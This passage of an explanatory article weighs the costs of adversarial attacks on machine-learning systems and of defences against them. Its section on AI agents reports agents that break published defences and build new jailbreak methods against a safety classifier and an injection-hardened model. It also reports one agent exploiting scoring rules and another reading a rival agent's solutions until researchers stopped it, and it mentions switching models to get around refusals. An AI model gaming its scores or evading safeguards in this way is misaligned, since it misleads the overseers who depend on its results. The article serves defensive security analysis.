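Hours don't fully measure skill either. The top three teams relied on their knowledge of how web pages work, and Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a contestant may also have guessed right early on. In a similar contest in 2020, participants had to get 50 malicious programs past a set of malware detectors without breaking the programs. The winners got all 50 past every detector with a simple, known technique. One of those detectors had won the defensive round and stopped 77% of the malware submitted. The winners needed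 hardly any computing, but they needed the experience to know which old technique to try.

### Building a tool that lasts

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in a July 2022 Twitter discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. He argued that the expensive part of an attack is engineering a tool that produces many different attacks with "no obvious watermarks", rather than calculating an adversarial example. Watermarks here are shared features that would let a defender recognize all the attacks. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if they were used on a large scale, forcing the attacker to rewrite the tool.

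Suppose an engineer takes two weeks to write such a tool. At $62 an hour, the 80 hours cost $4,960. The hypothetical spammer earns $2.90 per email and so recovers that amount after about 1,710 emails. To break even, the spammer has to send about 430 emails an hour if the defender blocks the tool's output after four hours, but only two or three an hour if the output varies enough to work for a month.

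Nobody tested Berlin's bet, and Sophos sells the protection in question. Battista Biggio, a well-known researcher on adversarial examples, replied that it depends on the attack, because harmless programs also contain some of the alterations. He added that the research had never aimed to defeat a complete commercial product. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two had different attackers in mind. Berlin was thinking of criminals who attack on a large scale, while many research papers describe someone who attacks subtly. A spy who wants to get one file past one detector doesn't need a tool with varied output, so avoids the cost that Berlin considers the largest.

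Research papers rarely help answer such questions. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 27% never mention economics. Another 57% try to measure what an attack or defense costs, but often leave out human time and expertise. Apruzzese and colleagues propose using the history of changes that programmers' tools keep automatically to estimate how long an attack's code took to write. They call this method imperfect. It works only for public code, which 51% of the papers provided. The history also shows when someone saved a change, but not how long they spent reading or trying ideas that failed.

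Published code also makes attacks cheaper, because an attacker who downloads it doesn't pay for the labor that went into it.

### Attackers who skip the preparation

Many real attackers seem to skip most of this work. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two reports when they searched for "evasion" and six when they searched for "adversarial machine learning".

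They then turned to the commercial phishing detector described near the start. It uses several image classifiers, which recognize logos, compare the look of pages and find login forms. In July 2022 it analyzed hundreds of thousands of pages and left 9,174 uncertain ones for people to check. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these, stopping once they had found 100 that looked like adversarial examples. Most of the other pages had confused the detector for ordinary reasons, such as a company's new logo.

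| What the phisher did | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the logo or other parts | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Added a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised the login wording | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

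The numbers add up to 147, so some phishers combined several tricks. None of the tricks requires a surrogate model, training data or test queries. At the engineer's wage, ten minutes of editing costs about $10, and many phishers earn far less than an engineer. Phishers also didn't have to invent the tricks, because they have used similar ones against text-recognition software for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues can't rule out that some of these phishers used gradients, as most research attacks do. A blurred logo can result from guesswork or from a calculation, and they say the only way to be certain is to ask the attacker. They still consider guesswork more likely, because it takes little effort and works. The sample also includes pages that the detector could not classify with confidence but that may never have reached a victim.

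### Paying for accounts

Some attacks need many accounts, which can cost more than the computing. *Gaming Consensus* estimates the cost of an attack on Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X. Users write notes about misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. A model learns from these ratings which users tend to disagree, and X displays a note only if users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. An attacker with several accounts can try to make them look like people with opposing views, then have them all support the same note. The researchers, several of whom work for X, simulated this with published data, not on the live site.

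They calculate the cost of manipulating one note as

C = c_m + n_v × n_a × c_a + n_v × c_v

Here c_m is the cost of training a model that predicts how notes will score, n_v is the number of votes needed, n_a is the number of accounts needed per vote, c_a is the cost of an account, and c_v is the cost of casting a vote. Each account can vote once on a note, so n_a is 1.

| Item | How the researchers price it | Cost |
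|---|---|---|
| Prediction model | Under $20 to process all notes, but a supplier's free allowance covers it | $0 |
| Ten accounts | One month of a $3 prepaid phone plan for each | $30.00 |
| Ten votes | Ten seconds each at California's minimum wage of $16.90 an hour | $0.50 |
| Total | | $30.50 |

Accounts make up 98% of this total. The calculation assumes that the three costs add up, that the tenth account costs as much as the first, and that the attacker can throw accounts away without losing a reputation. The second assumption may fail in a larger attack, because phone numbers could be cheaper in bulk, but a bigger group of accounts is easier to detect.

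The $30.50 leaves out part of the preparation. X accounts can't rate notes until they are six months old. If the attacker has to keep the phone plans that long, they cost $180 instead of $30. The accounts also need a history of ratings to make their views look different. In the simulation, each account first rated 100 notes. Ten accounts would need 1,000 ratings, which take almost three hours and cost about $50 at the same five cents per rating. Both items bring the total to $230.50, more than seven times the published figure.

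Accounts are still the largest item in that total, at 78%. But an attacker who can delay buying the phone plans until the last month pays only $80.50, and the largest item is then the $50 for preparatory ratings. Automating the ratings would make accounts the largest item again, though X offers no public interface for submitting ratings.

Ten votes are also too few to get most notes displayed. In the simulation, fewer than ten were enough for 7.0% to 10.7% of notes that scored below the median, depending on how extreme the accounts' apparent views could be, and for 27.2% to 31.6% of all notes below the display threshold. The simulation covered only the core of the system and left out X's other safeguards. A note that becomes visible also attracts ratings from real users, who may vote it down again.

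An attacker could reduce the cost per note by reusing the accounts. If the same ten accounts promoted ten notes in a month, the total would rise only from $230.50 to $235, or $23.50 per note. However, X looks for accounts that repeatedly vote together, so each reuse raises the risk of losing them. Companies that distill models also have to pay for accounts, on a larger scale. If each of the roughly 24,000 accounts in the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 had needed a $3 phone plan, the plans would have cost $72,000 a month.

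### Handing the work to AI agents

AI agents, which are language models that write and run code on their own, can now do some of the work of preparing an attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break published defenses against adversarial examples. The agents received each defense's code and 1,000 images to alter. A defense counted as broken if an agent cut its accuracy to less than half. Of the 75 defenses, 51 came from real research code and 24 from a course that had rewritten defenses to be easy to analyze.

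Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching examples but only 13% of the real defenses (17% elsewhere in the paper). The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real defenses, breaking 11 of 51 (about 21%), but broke only 54% of the teaching examples.

The model fees ranged from $0.51 per defense for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 for OpenAI's o1. Attempting all 75 defenses took 24 to 56 hours on one graphics processor, which adds $0.96 to $2.24 per defense at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. An attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore cost at most $2.75. If 13% of attempts on real defenses succeed, each success costs about $21, about the same as 20 minutes of the engineer's time.

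This price leaves out the human work that made the test possible. Carlini and colleagues started with 211 papers that had published code, but most of the code still didn't run after a few hours of manual effort, and they ended up with 46 usable papers. They also designed an agent for the task after general-purpose agents had failed to break a single defense. Spending three hours getting one target to run would cost an attacker $186 at the engineer's wage, far more than the agent costs. The agents had trouble with old code too, and none of them broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of a common software library.

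*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 70 security puzzles in which they could query an AI system but not see inside it. Each model usually had ten attempts per puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43 puzzles at least once and succeeded in 46.9% of its attempts. The agents took minutes on puzzles that typically take people hours or days, and the paper reports that they were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard ones.

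That ratio probably exaggerates the labor saved. If an agent took ten minutes, a person 5,000 times slower would take about 35 days, which seems more like the total time between opening a puzzle and solving it than the time spent working on it. Dawson and colleagues also work for the company that runs the puzzle platform. And every puzzle has a solution, whereas an attacker may spend days on a real target that has no weakness they can exploit.

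Both tests used models from early 2025, and later agents have done more than apply known attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers had agents develop, test and improve new attack methods with little human help. The table compares the agents' best results with those of the best existing methods. For the second target, the researchers had tuned the existing methods automatically.

| Target | Best existing method | Best method from an agent |
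|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that screens messages for harmful content | 48% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model hardened against instructions hidden in its input | 82% | 100% |

The 80% comes from the better of two runs. The main results give 75% for the other run, but an appendix gives 40% for the same method.

The agents ran on ordinary subscriptions that cost $20 to $200. On the second target, an agent with a $20 subscription matched the one with a $200 subscription. Each run also used five graphics processors at $3 an hour each, or $360 a day in total, so the hardware costs more than the $200 subscription after about 13 hours. A full day's run on the $20 subscription would cost $380, about as much as six hours of an engineer's work.

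The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. They started with a library of 33 published methods and mostly combined and tuned these instead of inventing fundamentally new ones. Without the library, the best agent did far worse, even though it had internet access and could start from one well-known method. An attacker gets this saving because other researchers have already done and published the work.

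The methods also require the target's weights, so an attacker still has the cost of getting the model file or a surrogate. But the attacker may have to pay for such a method only once. The agents developed one method on three smaller, unrelated models, and it beat Meta-SecAlign without further changes.

People still had to supervise the agents. One agent ran out of real improvements and began to exploit the scoring rules, which made its results look better without making the attack stronger. Another examined a competing agent's solutions and tried to build on them, until the researchers stopped it and went back to an earlier point. An attacker who doesn't notice such behavior may pay for days of computing and get a method that fails on the real target.

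### Cheaper attempts, uncertain results

Other tools automate prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. *AutoDojo* (2026) presents a generator that adapts these attacks to each defense, which a person would otherwise have to do. The paper reports that many defenses that stop a fixed set of attacks give only limited protection against adapted ones.

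*AutoPI* (2026) compares the computing costs of several such tools. One, called CtH, takes about 78 processor-hours to train, or $234 at $3 an hour, and then 1.8 processor-seconds per attempt. *AutoDojo* needs no training but takes 2.9 processor-seconds per attempt. CtH saves 1.1 seconds per attempt, worth less than a tenth of a cent, so it becomes the cheaper of the two only after about 255,000 attempts. The new tool in *AutoPI* needs no training and takes 0.6 seconds per attempt. These times are per attempt, not per success, and the researchers estimated CtH's training time after measuring only one of its three stages.

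A cheap tool doesn't always improve the attack. While testing its own defense, *APEX* (2026) tried *AutoDojo* against agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found little improvement over the original attacks. The paper stresses that this result applies only to that combination of tool and model. An attacker who gets such a result has to find out why or try another tool, and both take time.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often refused to complete ordinary hacking exercises. Smaller GPT-5.6 models had weaker safeguards and remained competitive, and DeepSeek v4 Flash had the lowest cost per solved exercise. If the same is true of attacks on machine learning models, an attacker can get around a refusal by switching to another model, perhaps a cheaper one.

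Lower labor costs can change which attack is worth making. Of the invented spammer's $20,000 in preparation, $5,000 went to reconnaissance and $15,000 to building the attack. If agents cut the building cost to $1,500, the break-even volume falls from about 6,900 emails to about 2,240. With 5,000 emails to send, the spammer would now earn $8,000 using the surrogate instead of losing $5,500.

The simple tricks from the earlier example, which cost $2,000 to set up, would then no longer be the best choice at any volume. They break even at about 2,860 emails, and at that volume the surrogate already earns more. If real costs fell this way, phishers who now blur logos might switch to more elaborate attacks, unless agents also made the simple tricks cheaper or better.

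These experiments don't support a 90% saving on the whole job. In the *AutoAdvExBench* and *Claudini* tests, people had already chosen the target, got it running and given the agents a way to score their attempts. A spammer attacking a filter that reveals little about its decisions would still have to do that work, and pay for accounts to test the filter with.

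## Can defenders deter attacks by raising initial costs?

If AI agents make preparation cheaper, defenders can try to make it expensive again. Under the break-even rule, an attacker needs more than I / E attempts to profit, so every dollar a defender adds to the initial cost I raises that number. The increase doesn't deter attackers who have already paid the initial cost.

### Which attackers stay away

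The hypothetical spammer spends $20,000 on preparation, earns $2.90 per email and breaks even at about 6,900 emails. If the defender adds $10,000 to the preparation cost, the break-even volume rises to about 10,300. A spammer with 5,000 emails to send would not have attacked anyway, and one with 100,000 still makes a profit of $260,000, down from $270,000. The extra cost deters only spammers who can send between 6,900 and 10,300 emails and have not yet built their surrogate.

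A high initial cost deters attackers less when they can spread it over several victims. If ten companies use the same filter, the spammer recovers the full $30,000 with about 1,030 emails to each. The cost deters even less when attackers share tools. A spammer who sells the finished attack to 50 others for $600 each recovers the $30,000 before sending any emails, and each buyer breaks even after 207 emails. A high initial cost therefore protects an unusual model with one owner better than a popular product.

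### How long does a surrogate last?

Defenders can also give an attacker less time to recover the initial cost by changing the model more often. If a surrogate costs I and is used for T attempts, it costs I / T per attempt. The spammer's surrogate and the rest of the attack cost $15,000 to build, or $1.50 per email if used for 10,000 emails. If the filter changes twice as often, they can be used for only 5,000 emails and cost $3.00 per email, more than the $2.90 each email earns. But this works only if the old surrogate stops being useful when the model changes, and the evidence on that is mixed.

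*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) has the best result for defenders. It took adversarial images made with four leading image classifiers from 2015, tested them on later models, and concluded that such images "do not transfer across time". However, the later models had new designs and years of improvements, and a weekly update changes a model far less.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested a smaller change, retraining the same model from a different random start. Attackers who could change ten bytes of a file succeeded 90% of the time against the model they had prepared on, but only 35% of the time against a retrained one. For the spammer, that drop would raise the break-even volume from about 2,400 emails to 8,500. But attackers who trained several models of their own and looked for changes that fooled all of them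 regained much of their lost success rate.

*NetGuise* (2026) disguises internet traffic from censors' classifiers. Its success rate fell much less when the target was an independently trained model of the same design as the surrogate, the model used to prepare the attack. The rate was 89% to 94% against the surrogate and 5.8 to 14.4 percentage points lower against the other models.

*REPLICANT* (2026) helps to show which parts of an attacker's preparation stop working when the target is updated. It trains a program to choose changes that get malicious files past a detector. When the surrogate and the target came from different periods, files prepared on the surrogate fooled the target 59.4% of the time. Running the trained program on the target itself succeeded 96.6% of the time, about as often as without the time gap. The attacker had to redo the files, which is recurring work, but could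 reuse the trained program, which is the resource-intensive part of the preparation.

Frequent updates can help an attacker who obtains each version. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) considers attackers who use all earlier versions together against the newest, and looks for ways to train versions that share fewer weaknesses. Raff and colleagues still recommend retraining, even quarterly, so that old attacks stop working. As evidence of its effect, they cite a study by Richards and colleagues, which varied the attacker's data but did not test retraining over time.

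### What other measures cost, and whom

Returning only the top answer, without probabilities, costs a provider almost nothing. In the 2016 experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, attackers needed up to 100 times as many queries under this restriction. But attackers who already have data from the target's task can do without the probabilities, according to the overview of extraction methods in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022). Honest customers also lose the probabilities, which they may need, for example, to decide which answers a person should check.

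Detecting reconnaissance doesn't affect honest users unless a detector mistakes one of them for an attacker. In the visibility study by Eykholt and colleagues, simple detectors caught most black-box attacks, but an attacker who mixed in enough harmless queries evaded them. The defender also has to keep records of each user's queries, which Dziedzic and colleagues say may be hard on a large scale. They also say that one well-known detector, PRADA, looks for the unnatural spacing of artificial queries and so misses attackers who send only ordinary images. Raff and colleagues suggest also looking more closely at customers whose queries don't fit what is known about them, such as someone who seems to live in France but sends a translation service many language pairs, none including French.

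Higher query prices mostly hurt honest customers. Papernot and colleagues' largest attack on Amazon's digit classifier used 6,400 queries, or $6.40 at a tenth of a cent each. If the price rose tenfold, the attacker would pay another $57.60, and a customer who makes a million queries a month would pay another $9,000 a month. A daily query limit is more selective. At 1,000 queries a day, the same attack would take a week, and most small customers wouldn't notice the limit. The attacker can get around it by opening more accounts, though, and neither measure affects someone who prepares the attack on a downloaded model.

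Account checks make that workaround harder. Raff and colleagues recommend barriers such as a credit card at sign-up, and say that bypassing them should take more effort or risk than attacking the model. Such checks are a much bigger obstacle to a company that distills a model through thousands of accounts than to an attacker who needs ten. Honest users also have to hand over personal details, and some won't have the right documents. Some defenders can't use account checks. A spam filter, for example, has to accept mail from strangers.

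Large rewards can also justify the effort of getting past a weak check. Raff and colleagues describe fraudsters who used stolen photographs and faked video to pass facial recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million. The researchers suggest replacing facial recognition with in-person registration and a cryptographic key, which would force the fraudsters to attack something other than the model.

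A provider can also make its answers less useful as training material. Dziedzic and colleagues review some defenses that distort the probabilities but keep the top answer, and others that give false answers to inputs that seem unrelated to the model's task. Shafran and colleagues' test showed that false answers do little against an attacker who has data like the target's own. False answers also mislead honest users whose inputs are unusual. Hidden watermarks in the answers don't raise the cost of preparation, and Dziedzic and colleagues point out that they can't help an owner who never sees the copy, for example because the attacker keeps it as a private surrogate.

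### Charging for queries in computation

Dziedzic and colleagues propose requiring more computation from users whose queries are more suspicious. Before releasing an answer, the service sends the user a puzzle. The user must find a piece of text that, when added to a given string and put through a scrambling function, produces a number that begins with k zeros in binary. This takes 2^k tries on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The service can check the solution with a single calculation.

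To set the difficulty of the puzzles, the service estimates how much each query reveals. It trains 50 or 250 additional models on its own data and has them vote on the answer to each query. The more they disagree, the more revealing the service considers the query. The service then compares the user's running total with what it would expect from an ordinary customer after the same number of queries, and the puzzles get exponentially harder as the gap grows.

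The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs from earlier examples.

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| Attacker with plenty of suitable photographs | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |
| Attacker who alters a few suitable photographs | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 200 seconds | 30.5% |
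| Attacker with photographs of other things | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Attacker with generated images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The attacker with photographs of other things needs 174 times as long, but 24 hours of computing costs only $72 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier, and the puzzles don't require an expensive graphics processor. The attacker with generated images pays about $2,200 on top of roughly $16,000 in query fees at Rekognition's prices, which fall after the first million images. The attacker with suitable photographs pays less than three cents and gets the best copy.

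The third row matters most for adversarial examples because it covers Papernot and colleagues' method of building a surrogate. On handwritten digits, the method produced a copy with 81.4% accuracy, and the puzzles added about 18 seconds. Papernot and colleagues' surrogate for MetaMind was about equally accurate, and MetaMind misclassified 84% of the adversarial examples made with it. The puzzles slowed the method almost eightfold on photographs of house numbers, but the copy was only 26% accurate.

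Ordinary customers in the tests waited 3% to 23% longer, and the design is meant to keep the total time below twice the original. But the tests assume that customers send typical inputs in random order. A company whose inputs differ from the training data could look like an attacker. Customers with slow computers wait longest, and the puzzles also waste electricity.

Fake accounts are another weakness, because the service keeps a separate total for each user. With the growth rate that Dziedzic and colleagues use, a gap of 925 units makes a puzzle about 1,000 times as long. If the attacker splits the gap evenly among ten accounts, each account's puzzles are only twice as long. To prevent this, Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty for each query separately, but they leave testing the idea to future work.

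### The dispute over secrecy

Merkle and colleagues conclude in *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that a rational defender "would try to hide as much as possible" about their infrastructure. This seems to conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a replaceable key. *Gaming Security by Obscurity* says the principle requires a system to withstand unhindered probing. It objects that this favors attackers, because they may probe the system without being probed in return.

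Machine learning research strongly supports the principle. According to Eykholt and colleagues, a well-known study found that most of the defenses it examined worked by obscuring the model's gradients, which attackers could easily get around. Tests against only uninformed attackers would have made those defenses look strong. Eykholt and colleagues still object to judging every defense against an attacker who knows everything and can query without limit. They consider a defense useful even if it only slows attackers down, because it gives the defender time to react.

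The two positions are compatible, because Kerckhoffs's principle is about what a defender may rely on and Merkle and colleagues' conclusion is about what a defender should reveal. A bank can test its fraud model against someone who has the weights and still keep them private. Every attack then takes the extra effort of discovering the secret, until it gets out. After that, the secret may add nothing, because one attacker can tell all the others. Proofpoint's scores, for instance, were in the headers of every email. Retraining a model to replace its weights is somewhat like changing a key, but less effective, since an old key stops working entirely while old attacks on the malware detector still worked 35% of the time.

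*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* measures how much a defender gains by keeping secret whether a model has been hardened against adversarial examples. The researchers ran nine attacks across 181 models, including the surrogates. Attacks generally worked better when the surrogate and target were either both hardened or both unhardened. The table shows the target's average error rate on a large collection of photographs under one of the attacks.

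| | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If defenders must announce whether they have hardened the model, their best choice is to harden it. The attacker then uses a hardened surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. If they can keep the choice secret, they do best to pick at random, using an ordinary model 21.5% of the time and a hardened one otherwise. The error rate is then 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so secrecy lowers it by 0.34 percentage points. Across 18 combinations of attack and image collection, secrecy lowered the error rate by between 0.02 and 1.04 points in 11 and made no difference in the other seven.

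Hiding whether a model is hardened gains the defender little, because the attacker can guess. In these games the defender should harden the model at least 78% of the time, so a hardened surrogate is usually the right choice. The choice of surrogate affects the attack far more than the secret does. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with an ordinary surrogate raised the error rate of hardened models by 4.61 points, and the best with a hardened surrogate raised it by 17.19. The games also leave out costs. An attacker who doesn't know which surrogate to use may prepare both, so the secret can double part of the initial cost even when it hardly changes the success rate. Hiding the model's weights or training data is probably worth much more than hiding whether it is hardened.

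### When is an attack too expensive to worry about?

Raff and colleagues argue that many attacks already cost so much that most companies needn't harden their models. They call an attack "impractical" if the information it requires would be unreasonably expensive to get, and put all white-box attacks in this group. For example, someone able to steal a hospital's image-reading model and alter a scan unnoticed could more easily change the patient's record.

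They combine this with a simple calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by hardening it, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and none fools the hardened one. If all errors are equally expensive, hardening is worthwhile only if

z < A × p

If an unhardened model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate to make no more errors overall. In the published case that Samsinger and colleagues used in their game, hardening lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, so by this rule attacks would have to exceed 8.3% of inputs for hardening to reduce errors. Training a hardened model also takes 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. In the first example, a hardened model with 94.5% accuracy makes 0.45 fewer errors per 100 inputs. If each error costs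 $1, an extra $100,000 for training pays off after about 22 million inputs.

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the result changes if attacks do more damage than ordinary mistakes. If an error caused by an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the same company could accept a hardened model with only 86.3% accuracy. They also make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products, because these face richer attackers or offer larger rewards.

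Raff and colleagues' classification is harder to defend when the model is easy to get. White-box access costs nothing if the weights are public, and about a dollar's worth of labor for many phone apps. Raff and colleagues accept that hardening makes sense if users can take the product apart, as happened with the antivirus program Cylance, but they still rate the chance of white-box attacks as close to zero in their table. The ratings are their own judgments about an average company.

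They also note that attackers with imperfect knowledge have succeeded at most 33% of the time in realistic tests. But once the preparation is paid for, the hypothetical spammer needs a success rate of only 14% to profit from each email.

Raff and colleagues doubt that stealing a model by querying it makes sense, since building one may be easier and the thief will always be behind the owner. Copying a translation service with over 100 languages would mean repeating a published attack more than 5,000 times. This is a good argument about competitors who want the whole product, but someone who wants to fool the service in one language pair needs to copy only the model for that pair and doesn't need to keep up with the owner.

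The share of attacks, p, may also rise if many companies follow the advice, because attackers could then spread the cost of one tool over more unhardened models. Raff and colleagues expect that attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in as ordinary security improves, so they want companies to plan for hardening.

### The cheapest deterrent

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) calculates how much a defender should spend to make an attack unprofitable. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds. Here the defender commits first, paying to find flaws in an AI system and to repair them after a break-in. The attacker sees this and decides how much effort to put into finding a flaw before the defender does.

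Let m be the rate at which the defender finds flaws, μ the rate at which the defender ends a break-in, v the attacker's gain per unit of time inside, r the attacker's productivity and c the cost of a unit of effort, which the attacker pays in advance. The first bit of effort gains the attacker v × r / (m × μ) per unit and costs c, so the attacker stays away if

m × μ ≥ v × r / c

Doubling the attacker's cost halves what the defender needs on the left. Since only the product matters, the defender can save money by dividing the budget between finding and repairing. Let κ and η be the prices of raising m and μ by one unit, m₀ and δ their starting values, and θ the right side of the condition. If the defender has to raise both rates, the cheapest deterrent costs

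2√(κηθ) − κm₀ − ηδ

The table applies the model to one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, in which κ is 0.6, η is 1.2, v is 4, and r and both starting rates are 1. They chose these values for illustration, not from data on real attacks.

| Attacker's cost per unit of effort | Discovery rate needed | Repair rate needed | Cost of the cheapest deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 4.99 |
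| 0.6 | 3.65 | 1.83 | 2.58 |
| 1.2 | 2.58 | 1.29 | 1.30 |
| 2.4 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

If another measure, such as account checks, doubled the attacker's cost from 0.6 to 1.2, the defender would save 1.28 on deterrence. The measure would be worth buying if it cost less than that, including the inconvenience to honest users, which the model leaves out.

Deterrence isn't always worth the cost. In the example, the defender loses 8 per unit of time during a break-in. When attacks cost as little as in the first row, the defender does better to spend about 1.7 on defenses and accept expected losses of about 2.0 than to spend 4.99 on deterrence. With the smaller budget, the attacker succeeds 58% of the time, but the defender ends each break-in sooner.

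In the model, attackers can see the defenses exactly and face no fixed initial cost, because they can buy as little effort as they like. If c is 1 and the defender spends nothing extra, the attacker's best expected profit is 1, so adding a fixed cost above 1 would deter the attacker. But if the same flaw works on ten systems and is worth ten times as much, the best expected profit rises to about 28, and the fixed cost would have to exceed that.
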